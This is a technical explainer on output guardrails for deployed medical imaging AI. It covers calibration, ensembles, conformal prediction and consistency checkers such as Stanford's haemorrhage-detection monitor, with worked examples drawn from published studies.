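# Output guardrails for deployed medical AI: uncertainty estimates, redundant checks and platform safety nets

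## What output guardrails are and why clinical AI needs them

An output guardrail checks a single result from a clinical AI system after the system produces it and before, or just as, a clinician relies on it. The guardrail can release the result, attach a warning to it or withhold it. Most work on these guardrails comes from radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, because most clinical AI is there. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

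A patient falls, and the emergency department takes a CT scan of the head. The hospital's software sends the scan to an AI model, the primary model, which detects intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). Before the model runs, a small program confirms that the file is a CT scan of a head and that the patient kept still enough for a usable image. The primary model then reports no haemorrhage, and a checker, which is a separate model or program, tests that answer. If the checker finds no problem, the answer goes to the radiologist. If it raises a flag, meaning a signal that the answer may be wrong, the radiologist either gets the answer with a warning or gets no AI answer and reads the scan unaided. Withholding the answer and passing the case to a clinician is called deferral. In both cases the hospital's record should show what the model returned, what the checker did with it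 and who read the scan.

### Checks on inputs, checks on outputs, and monitoring

People often call everything in that chain "monitoring", which groups together three jobs that catch different failures. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a safety roadmap for radiology AI from a group of universities, hospitals and companies, distinguishes them.

Input checks assess the scan, not the model's answer. Cardoso and colleagues describe four kinds, which check whether the file is the expected type of image, whether its labels name the right body part, whether the scanner settings (resolution, use of contrast dye) fall within the permitted range, and whether noise, movement or foreign objects spoil the image. A model that detects bleeds can still miss a very small one in a technically perfect scan that passes all four checks.

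Output guardrails judge the answer on that one scan.

Population monitoring looks at many answers together, over weeks or months, for drift: a change in the inputs, the patients or the model that alters performance. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe two ways to do it. Where the hospital has ground truth, the best available statement of the correct answer for each case, it can compute a measure such as accuracy on recent cases and raise an alarm when

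recent accuracy < accuracy at validation − δ,

with δ a margin fixed in advance. Where it has no ground truth, it can only compare the spread of the model's recent outputs with the spread in an earlier period, and an alarm then means that something has changed, which may or may not be the model getting worse.

This kind of monitoring can rarely detect a failure on a single case. Suppose the detector reads 1,000 scans a month and reports a bleed in 220 of them. If it had missed one more bleed, the count would have been 219, a change too small to trigger any sensible alarm. Case-by-case checks, in turn, can miss a gradual change. A new scanner might cause the detector to give slightly too many positive answers, each plausible enough to pass the check, while the monthly total creeps up. Guan and colleagues call the sudden failure on one odd input a "hard failure" and the slow decline a "soft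 failure". People probably confuse guardrails with monitoring partly because both can use the same uncertainty scores. A guardrail can use the score for one scan, while monitoring can use the average of a month's scores.

### Five kinds of output check

Cardoso and colleagues list five approaches to checking outputs. In uncertainty estimation, the primary model gives each answer an uncertainty score, and the hospital reviews the answers with high scores. A consistency check runs the same scan through several independent models built for the same task and compares their answers. Logical constraints are fixed rules that apply however confident the model is, for example that an estimated volume must lie within an expected range. An estimate of a haemorrhage larger than the skull would break this rule. Distribution monitoring tracks outputs over time, and a sudden shift suggests a problem. Human-in-the-loop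 review sends a percentage of outputs to experts, and frequent disagreement suggests that the model is poor.

Two of the five checks, distribution monitoring and human review, are closer to population monitoring than to guardrails. Distribution monitoring cannot stop a wrong answer about one patient, for the reason just given. Human review can, but only in the cases reviewers sample. If they sample 5% at random, about 95 of every 100 wrong answers go unreviewed. Uncertainty scores, comparison with other models and fixed rules can act on every case, but each has an obvious way to fail. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, several models can share a mistake, and a wrong answer can satisfy every rule.

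Manufacturers rarely build any of this in. Cardoso and colleagues write that such mechanisms are "only seldom in place", though they give no survey or count to support this. They propose that the hospital's platform, the software layer that sends cases to many AI models and returns the results, should supply them instead. Little appears to have changed by May 2026, when the Stanford brief by Fang and colleagues still described most deployed radiology systems as lacking robust performance monitoring.

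### Why testing before approval cannot do the job

A device that has passed a regulator's review still needs a second line of defence, partly because a test on past cases yields only a rate. If a detector is right on 94% of scans, for example, the radiologist cannot know from that rate whether tonight's scan is one it gets right or one of the 6% it gets wrong, even if the estimate of the rate is perfect.

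When a clinical AI returns an answer, there is not yet a correct answer to check it against. For a brain scan, the ground truth is usually an expert's reading, sometimes supported by later scans or the patient's course, and the AI is meant to return something before all of that exists. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that correct labels are often late, costly or missing even for monitoring, which is a slower task. A guardrail therefore has to infer from indirect signs that an answer is probably wrong.

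A model's error rate can also change. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model learns to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at a hospital where 10% of patients have it. The model may then underestimate the risk at a second hospital where 20% have it. According to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), retrospective tests and static benchmarks can give a baseline for a device but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The document lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and hospital infrastructure among the things that can affect performance.

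Sometimes the model changes as well. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave the language model GPT-4 the same radiology training exam questions twice, some months apart, and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Ordinary randomness in the model's replies may explain part of that figure, so it is weak evidence of decline. It does show that a test result may guarantee little about the model's answers months later.

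Most commercial products reach hospitals as black-box models, meaning the hospital cannot inspect their weights, training data or intermediate values. Fang and colleagues point out that nearly all the research techniques for estimating a model's confidence in real time need at least one of these. In practice, this shortens the list of five. A hospital can compare a black-box detector with other models, apply rules to its answers and have experts review a sample, but it can use the detector's own uncertainty only if the vendor supplies it.

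Output guardrails are meant to show clinicians which AI results need close checking. A careful radiologist with enough time may be the best guardrail available, but people tend to lean on a machine's answer. Fang and colleagues list this habit, known as automation bias, among the ways AI could increase misdiagnosis. They also say that clinicians now often verify every AI result in detail, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save.

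### How many devices, and how little follow-up

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The update of 4 September 2026 brought it to 1,614 entries, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs counts 335 authorisations in 2025, compared with 42 in the two decades to 2015. The true number of authorised devices is probably higher. The FDA cautions on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive, since staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

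Most of these devices came through a route called 510(k), which requires a finding that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). There is little evidence that these devices benefit patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked the devices cleared by December 2025 to trial registries and publications. The study found 34 with a registered prospective trial and three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

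Follow-up after sale looks no better. Dolin and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure may be too low, because the FDA says its public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain, so some manufacturers may have plans that outside reviewers cannot find. A surveillance plan would normally monitor results in aggregate rather than check each one as a guardrail does, so a device with a plan could still let every individual error through.

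A health department spokesperson told the trade outlet MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, but none that used generative AI. A lawyer quoted in the same article said that most generative tools on the market keep to uses that do not trigger device rules, such as administrative work. Regulators may never test a language model sold for those uses, which would leave safety more dependent on the checks that the hospital or vendor runs on its output. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

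### Counting errors

Claims about guardrails rest on a few measures of accuracy, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. A trauma centre runs the haemorrhage detector on 1,000 head scans, and experts later determine which patients had a bleed.

| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a bleed | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Detector reports no bleed | 20 | 760 | 780 |
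| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the detector finds, 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it correctly calls clear, 760 of 800, or 95%. A radiologist looking at a single answer needs a different figure, the chance that the answer is right. This is the positive predictive value for a positive answer (180 of 220, or 82%) and the negative predictive value for a negative answer (760 of 780, or 97%).

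Predictive values depend on prevalence even when the detector does not change. If the detector is moved to an outpatient clinic where 2% of patients have a bleed, 20 of 1,000 scans will show one. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the detector finds 18 of those bleeds and wrongly calls 49 of the other 980 scans positive. Only 18 of its 67 positive answers are right, so the positive predictive value drops from 82% to 27%.

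The same arithmetic applies to the checker, except that the condition it looks for is a wrong output. At the trauma centre, the detector made 60 errors (40 false positives and 20 missed bleeds) and gave 940 correct answers. If the checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, it catches 48 errors, misses 12 and raises 94 false flags. About one flag in three is justified, even though the checker's rates sound rather good.

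At the clinic, the balance between errors caught and false flags depends heavily on which answers the checker examines. Among the 67 positive answers, 49 are wrong, and a checker with the same rates would catch about 39 of them and raise about 2 false flags. Among the 933 negative answers, only 2 are wrong, and checking these answers would raise about 93 false flags. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a checker on nearly 3,000 real brain studies. Warnings on positive answers improved accuracy at every prevalence they considered, but at low prevalence the false alarms on negative answers often outweighed the possible gains.

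### Scoring an outline

Some models draw instead of answering yes or no. A segmentation is an outline of an organ or lesion on a medical image, and a radiologist might use one to measure how large a haemorrhage is. An outline is seldom simply right or wrong, so researchers score how well it overlaps with an expert's. The usual measure is the Dice score:

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of pixels inside the model's outline, B is the set inside the expert's, |A| and |B| are the numbers of pixels in each, and |A∩B| is the number they share. If the model's outline covers 100 pixels, the expert's covers 80 and they share 72, the score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80. The score ranges from 0, when the outlines share no pixels, to 1, when they are identical.

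The same error lowers the Dice score more for small structures than for large ones. If a model's outline of a square lesion of 4 by 4 pixels is shifted sideways by one pixel, it shares 12 of 16 pixels with the correct outline, and Dice is 0.75. The same shift on a square of 20 by 20 leaves 380 of 400 pixels shared and a Dice of 0.95. With a single pass mark for all organs and lesions, the same error would therefore count as a failure on a small structure and a near-perfect result on a large one. Dice also doesn't measure where the outlines disagree, so an outline that is slightly loose all round can score the same as one that cuts off a clinically important corner.

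The formula needs B, the expert's outline, which researchers have for their test images. Nobody has drawn one yet for a new scan, so a segmentation guardrail has to estimate the score without it.

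## Confidence and uncertainty estimates from the model itself

A neural network that classifies scans already computes a number that could serve as a warning. In its last step it gives each possible label a raw score, known as a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_j is the logit for label j, and the sum runs over all labels. If a haemorrhage detector gives a logit of 3 to "bleed" and 0 to "no bleed", exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, so "bleed" gets a probability of 20.1/21.1, or about 95%. The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. The simplest output guardrail flags every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off.

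### Why 95% need not mean right 95 times in 100

The softmax formula makes the model's output numbers positive and makes them sum to 1, but it doesn't take into account how often the model has been right. Training also tends to inflate these numbers, because it rewards the network for pushing the probability of the correct label towards 1, even after the network gets nearly every training image right. A confidence of 99% is justified on those images, but on new images the network makes more mistakes and is often just as confident.

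Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. A medical-imaging tutorial, *UQMIA* (2026), gives the plain version: among cases with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

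ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. The top confidence bin contains 800 of them, with an average confidence of 95%, and 91% are right. The other 200 have an average confidence of 70%, and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052.

A guardrail depends mainly on ranking, meaning that wrong answers should get lower confidence than right ones, and ECE doesn't measure that. For example, suppose a detector calls every scan clear with 80% confidence at a trauma centre where 20% of patients have a bleed. It is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it misses every bleed. Because every scan gets the same confidence, a guardrail can't use it to separate the missed bleeds from the scans that are actually clear.

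ECE also treats the recorded label as the truth. A single label hides any disagreement among experts about an image, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as a largely unaddressed source of calibration error. Many researchers don't measure calibration at all. A review of AI for fetal ultrasound, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), found a calibration measure in only 19 of 78 studies.

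### Temperature scaling

The most common way to correct a model's confidence estimates is to divide every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. A developer picks the T that best fits a set of validation cases with known answers. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it.

| Temperature | Scan A, logits (3, 0) | Scan B, logits (1, 0) |
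|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Scan A has higher confidence than scan B at every temperature. With two labels, this ordering holds for any pair of scans, so a hospital that flags the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence will flag the same scans before and after the correction. With three or more labels, the model's chosen label never changes, but two scans can occasionally swap places in the confidence ranking. Temperature scaling therefore catches no extra errors for a given number of flags. It does make the percentage more meaningful, which matters to a clinician who reads it and to anyone choosing a cut-off. In the fetal ultrasound review, 11 studies used temperature scaling, and it cut ECE by a median of 56%.

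Using one temperature for all labels can work poorly when some labels are rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. A single temperature that corrects the average confidence can leave the rare class worse calibrated than before. This matters most in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and nearly all of them are background. Li and colleagues say that an early study of confidence in medical segmentation (Mehrtash and colleagues, 2020) used a method that adjusts all classes alike. They instead fit a separate temperature for each class.

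### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Two popular methods get more than one opinion on each scan and measure how far the opinions spread.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by running the same scan through a network many times with dropout left on. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. With dropout on, each run uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different probability. The method reports the average of these probabilities as the answer and uses their standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

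In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran a network repeatedly on each retinal photograph to detect damage caused by diabetes, and used the spread of its answers to measure uncertainty. For one diseased eye, every run gave a probability of 1.0, so the uncertainty was zero. For another eye, the network wrongly answered "diseased", with an average probability of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27. On 53,576 test images, sending the most uncertain 20% to a doctor raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. Per 1,000 images, the network makes about 130 errors, and the 200 referred images contain at least 50 of them, compared with about 26 if the 200 were picked at random. The method therefore works, but up to 80 errors remain in the 800 images that no doctor checks.

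The referred images also tended to be ones a doctor would find difficult. At one cut-off, nearly 20% of them came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of those not referred.

*Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, a 2022 review by Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, covered 30 studies, 24 of them on medical images. It found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method for estimating uncertainty.

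A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their answers. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built an ensemble of five networks to decide which thyroid nodules need a needle biopsy. They trained the networks on the same images, calibrated each separately, and averaged the five probabilities of cancer. Their guardrail sent an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much. Otherwise, it recommended a biopsy if the average probability was high and no biopsy if it was low, and sent everything in between to a radiologist.

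The guardrail was tested on 5,000 images from the dataset used to develop the ensemble, and each image was tested only by networks that had not trained on it. The guardrail sent 31% of the images to a radiologist. It suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 cancers and sent another 708 for review. The study didn't include the radiologists' readings, so those 708 count as neither caught nor missed.

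Both methods cost more than a single softmax. Dropout needs many runs per scan, although Leibig and colleagues put the total at about 200 milliseconds per image, and an ensemble multiplies the cost of training. (An ensemble that a hospital builds to watch someone else's model is a different arrangement from one built into the model.)

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

An ensemble can be unsure for two reasons, and a little arithmetic separates them. Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For two labels with probabilities q and 1 − q, using natural logarithms, it is

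H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

It is zero when q is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at q = 0.5. The entropy of the ensemble's average probability then splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term goes by the name of mutual information. Two small ensembles, each with two members, show the difference.

| | Member probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
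|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble 1 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| Ensemble 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The two ensembles have the same average prediction, but their uncertainty has different sources. In ensemble 1, each member makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, which suggests that the training data was insufficient to determine how to read this kind of scan. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training data should reduce it. In ensemble 2, every member gives the two possible readings similar probabilities. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or real ambiguity in the image, so a repeat scan may help more than a better model.

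The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is rough in practice. Loftus and colleagues point out that the two have overlapping causes, and Sadib and colleagues call their disagreement score only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

Disagreement can also be the wrong score to use for flagging answers. Sadib and colleagues compared how well three scores ranked wrong answers first for flagging. They measured this with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over every possible share it might keep, so lower is better. Disagreement scored 0.045, the confidence of the ensemble's average scored 0.031, and the confidence of a single network scored 0.032 on average across the five. The table above suggests why. Disagreement is zero in ensemble 2, although an answer given at 50% confidence is wrong about half the time.

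It is still unclear whether more elaborate methods beat a plain softmax. Leibig and colleagues found that softmax uncertainty did much worse than dropout. For mild disease, using it to refer up to about 30% of images was worse than referring them at random. But *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites later comparisons in which the elaborate methods did not consistently outperform a single network's confidence. In the fetal ultrasound review, deep ensembles had the lowest ECE in five head-to-head comparisons, but this is stronger evidence that they are well calibrated than that they rank cases well by uncertainty. Developers probably have to test both kinds of method on their own task.

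### Conformal prediction

Unlike the scores described so far, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about error rates. It returns a set of labels instead of a single answer, and makes the set large enough to contain the correct label at a rate chosen in advance. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs n calibration cases with known answers that were not used in training.

1. For each calibration case, take 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly on that case.
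2. Choose an error target α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, keep every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than that value.
4. Release the answer if exactly one label remains. Otherwise, defer to a clinician.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.65, the rule keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.35. For a scan with 92% for "bleed" and 8% for "no bleed", the rule keeps only "bleed", and the guardrail releases it. For a scan with 58% and 42%, the rule keeps both labels, so the scan goes to the radiologist.

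If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, in no special order (statisticians call such cases exchangeable), its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are not calibrated, although a bad model produces larger sets.

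Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied the method to prostate biopsies. Their AI alone made 14 errors in 794 biopsies when deciding whether cancer was present. Adding conformal prediction at a stated confidence of 99.9% left one error and sent 175 biopsies (22%) to a pathologist, or about 13 reviews for each error avoided. They also tested 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns that barely appeared in the AI's training data. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 143 of the 179 biopsies, including all 36 cases of adenosis, a harmless condition that resembles cancer.

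The 99.9% is better read as a strict cut-off than as a guarantee. By the counting rule in step 2, an error target of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration cases. Olsson and colleagues had 837 in total, which they split to calibrate benign tissue and cancer separately.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label) is an average over many patients, not a probability for any one scan. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage with a particular small calibration set can differ from the target. With 99 calibration cases, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage in real deployments can fall below the target for this reason.

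Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in one group. Mehrtens and colleagues give a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for the white patients and 62% for the black patients still averages just over 90%. In a real dataset of seven skin conditions, they found that coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma, the reverse of what a dermatologist would want. Calibrating each group separately, as Olsson and colleagues did with benign and cancerous tissue, fixes this in principle. But each group then needs its own calibration cases, and there may be too few for rare diseases.

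Coverage of 90% does not guarantee that single-label answers are right 90% of the time. Suppose a method gives 80% of patients a correct single label, 10% both labels and 10% a wrong single label. Coverage is 90%, and the single labels are right 89% of the time. If the method instead gives 90% of patients both labels and 10% a wrong single label, coverage is still 90%, but every single label is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues use these two cases to show how little the guarantee controls when there are only two possible answers. They name the study by Olsson and colleagues as one that relies on single-label sets for accuracy. Those sets were very accurate on the first 794 biopsies, but the conformal guarantee did not ensure that accuracy, which came from the network's probabilities.

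With two labels, the method amounts to a confidence cut-off. In the worked example, it keeps both labels for a scan exactly when the model's confidence is 65% or less. The conformal calculation adds a principled way to choose that cut-off.

### A 60% cut-off for brain haemorrhage

Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a hand-picked cut-off on 2,960 head CT scans from the University Hospital of Würzburg. Their detector, a Siemens Healthineers prototype, found 294 of 314 haemorrhages and raised 101 false alarms. It also gave each answer a confidence score between 50% and 100%. The score combines the prediction's distance from the decision threshold, after calibration, with the model's internal uncertainty.

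The researchers tried cut-offs from 55% to 100% in steps of five and chose 60%. Any scan with a score below 60% counts as suspicious, even if the detector found no bleed. AUC rose from 0.797 to 0.865. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rule added 73 scans for radiologists to check, or 2.46% of the total.

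A detector with the reported sensitivity of 93.6% and specificity of 96.2% must have an AUC of at least 0.90, so the reported AUC of 0.797 probably describes the confidence score and not the detector. The error counts are more useful, although the paper gives 20 missed bleeds before the rule and 16 after it but describes the difference as three. If the difference is four, radiologists would find one missed bleed for about every 18 extra scans they checked. About 5% of the low-confidence negatives were missed bleeds, compared with 0.8% of all the detector's negatives, so the score does help identify errors.

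A hospital should expect a smaller benefit than this from its own cut-off. The researchers chose 60% using the same scans on which they reported the benefit, and all the scans came from one centre and one model of scanner. The radiology report served as ground truth, and scans were reviewed again only where the report and the AI disagreed, so a bleed that both missed would count as a correct answer.

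The rule also failed to catch about 16 of the 20 bleeds the detector missed. On those scans, the detector was at least 60% confident in its wrong answer.

### At another hospital or on another scanner

All these methods use past cases to determine what a given score means. That meaning can change when the images come from a different source, and in most recent tests it did. In the fetal ultrasound review, median ECE was 0.08 on a study's own test images and 0.17 after a change such as a different scanner vendor.

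In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung, using chest X-rays from a Stanford dataset. When they tested the networks on X-rays from another hospital system, AUC fell by 7 to 13 points, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the Stanford figures are based on only 202 images. They then applied temperatures fitted on the Stanford images at the new site without refitting them. ECE barely changed, and average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and disease, for example from 72% to 76%.

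That second result is less surprising than it looks, because the fitted temperatures were all between 0.75 and 0.82, and any temperature below 1 raises confidence on every answer, right or wrong. The study does show how fitting on one hospital's images can produce the wrong correction for another. The networks were underconfident on the Stanford images, so the fit raised their confidence, and they kept this correction at a hospital where they made more mistakes.

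Ensembles have had similar trouble. Sadib and colleagues froze their thyroid system and ran it on 614 images from a second dataset. ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The setting that had sent 31% of images to a radiologist now sent 63%, so the guardrail did respond to the change, but the answers it still released were worse. Of the nodules it recommended for biopsy, 62% were cancers, against a target of 95%. Cancer was less common in the second dataset, but that alone would have lowered the figure only to about 83%. A stricter setting, which the researchers had chosen in advance for this test, sent 83.7% of images for review, and still only 76.6% of the nodules it recommended for biopsy were cancers.

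A change of site breaks the assumption behind the proof for conformal prediction. When Olsson and colleagues trained on images from one scanner and tested on another, the error rate exceeded the limit at every level they tried. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a worse failure in models that predict chronic kidney disease. Against a target of 0.90, coverage was 0.97 on the original data and as low as 0.22 on another hospital's. Two of the models still gave a single label to at least 99% of patients, so their answers would have looked confident to a clinician even though about three in four would have been wrong.

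A change in the mix of patients can be enough to push coverage below the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues saw this happen when they resampled the same tissue images, from the original clinics, to change the proportions of tumour and normal tissue.

The kidney study suggests using a drop in coverage as an alarm, and Olsson and colleagues needed only 10 to 49 biopsies to detect a change of scanner or laboratory. But measuring coverage requires the correct answers, so this alarm is suited to monitoring populations and comes too late for the first patients.

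### Confident errors on unfamiliar images

A softmax output cannot indicate "none of these" because it always divides 100% of the probability among the model's classes. A haemorrhage detector given a photograph of a dog will still split the probability between "bleed" and "no bleed", possibly 99 to 1.

Dropout is of limited help in detecting inputs unlike the training data. Leibig and colleagues trained a small network to separate two groups of points in two dimensions and mapped its uncertainty. The uncertainty was high wherever the boundary between the groups could plausibly have run, but could be low in empty regions far from any training point. They also tested their retina networks on 49,101 ordinary photographs of objects and animals. Uncertainty was higher on average for these photographs, but the values overlapped heavily with those for real retinal images, many of which were hard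 to judge.

A separate test for unfamiliar images did better. Leibig and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, on the internal features their detector computed from retinal images. The autoencoder rebuilt the features of new retinal images well and those of the everyday photographs badly, so a large rebuilding error could flag an unfamiliar image.

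Such a test may miss an image that looks normal but still misleads the model. Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of the X-ray drove each answer. In 15 of 18 cases where one network correctly and confidently reported a collapsed lung, it relied on the same upper part of the right lung. It relied on the same area in all eight cases where it was confident and wrong. The researchers suspect that many collapsed lungs in the Stanford data followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side, and that the network learned the location instead of the disease. This evidence is only suggestive, since it rests on a few dozen heat maps. But the eight misread images were ordinary chest X-rays and may not have looked unfamiliar.

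Evidential networks try to build the missing "I don't know" into the model. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, describes them as networks that treat their outputs as evidence for a distribution over possible answers. They need only one run per scan. Li and Zhou (2026), in *ClinNet*, use one to grade arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 to 4. It outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, where γ is the predicted grade and the uncertainty about that grade is

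variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

With α = 3 and β = 1, plenty of evidence (ν = 10) gives a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about a fifth of a grade. With little evidence (ν = 0.5), the standard deviation is a whole grade. Training adds a penalty when the network estimates more evidence than the data support. Li and Zhou report that the resulting uncertainty flagged unfamiliar images and possible misdiagnoses. This may not hold in general, because the penalty acts only on training images, and nothing forces the evidence to be low on a kind of image the network has never seen.

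The most dependable remedy is probably also the dullest, which is to recalibrate with local cases. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the promised coverage at new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 images from them. Someone has to supply the correct answers for those images, and do it again for each new site. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends more flexible forms of conformal prediction for brain scans from several hospitals. Weighted versions give more influence to old cases that resemble the new site's, using the ratio

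w(x) = density of x at the new site / density of x at the old site

They don't need new labels, but someone has to estimate the ratio, and the method assumes that the same image still means the same diagnosis. Adaptive versions adjust the cut-off as results come in, so they need the correct answers reasonably soon.

A hospital can use only the methods that the vendor's product supports. Dropout and evidential outputs need access to the network. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction need only the probabilities, so a hospital could apply them to a black-box detector that reports its confidence. Some products return only a verdict. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) notes that calibration and conformal methods both assume a continuous score, but that such models do not provide one and their answers also vary with the wording of the prompt.

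## A second, independent model that repeats the task

If a product returns only a verdict, a hospital has no score to calibrate, but it can still run a consistency check, which compares the primary model's answer with those of separately trained checkers. If four of five checkers agree with the primary model, the confidence score is 80%. The check's only inputs are the scan and the primary model's answer, which the hospital already has.

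The method depends on the models making different mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so comparing answers cannot reveal an error that all the models make.

### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker of this kind for brain bleeds, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). It consists of five neural networks, each of which classifies a head CT scan as "bleed" or "no bleed". The larger version uses two standard families of network design, with two ResNets and three DenseNets. The researchers trained all five networks on 18,370 labelled scans from a 2019 public competition, about 41% of which showed a bleed. They tested the EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

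EMM checked two primary models. One was an FDA-cleared commercial product whose design and training data the vendor keeps secret. The other was the open-source model that came second in the 2019 competition. The researchers retrained the open-source model on half of the competition scans and trained EMM on the other half, so that they would not learn from the same examples. The researchers could not ensure this for the commercial product because they don't know whether the vendor used the competition scans. The results were similar for both models, and the figures below are for the commercial one.

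The researchers sorted answers into three levels of confidence, with different cut-offs for positive and negative answers.

| Networks that agree | Primary model reports a bleed | Primary model reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 of 5 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 of 5 | Decreased | Decreased |

When the confidence label is "decreased", the radiologist may disregard the AI's answer and read the scan as usual. A negative answer gets this label only if all five networks report a bleed. If the primary model misses a bleed that four of the five networks report, the radiologist still sees ordinary confidence. Expert radiologists helped set these cut-offs from the primary model's accuracy at each level of agreement. This was apparently done on the test scans themselves, so another hospital should expect somewhat worse results.

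### How many errors the five networks shared

| | Primary model right | Primary model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
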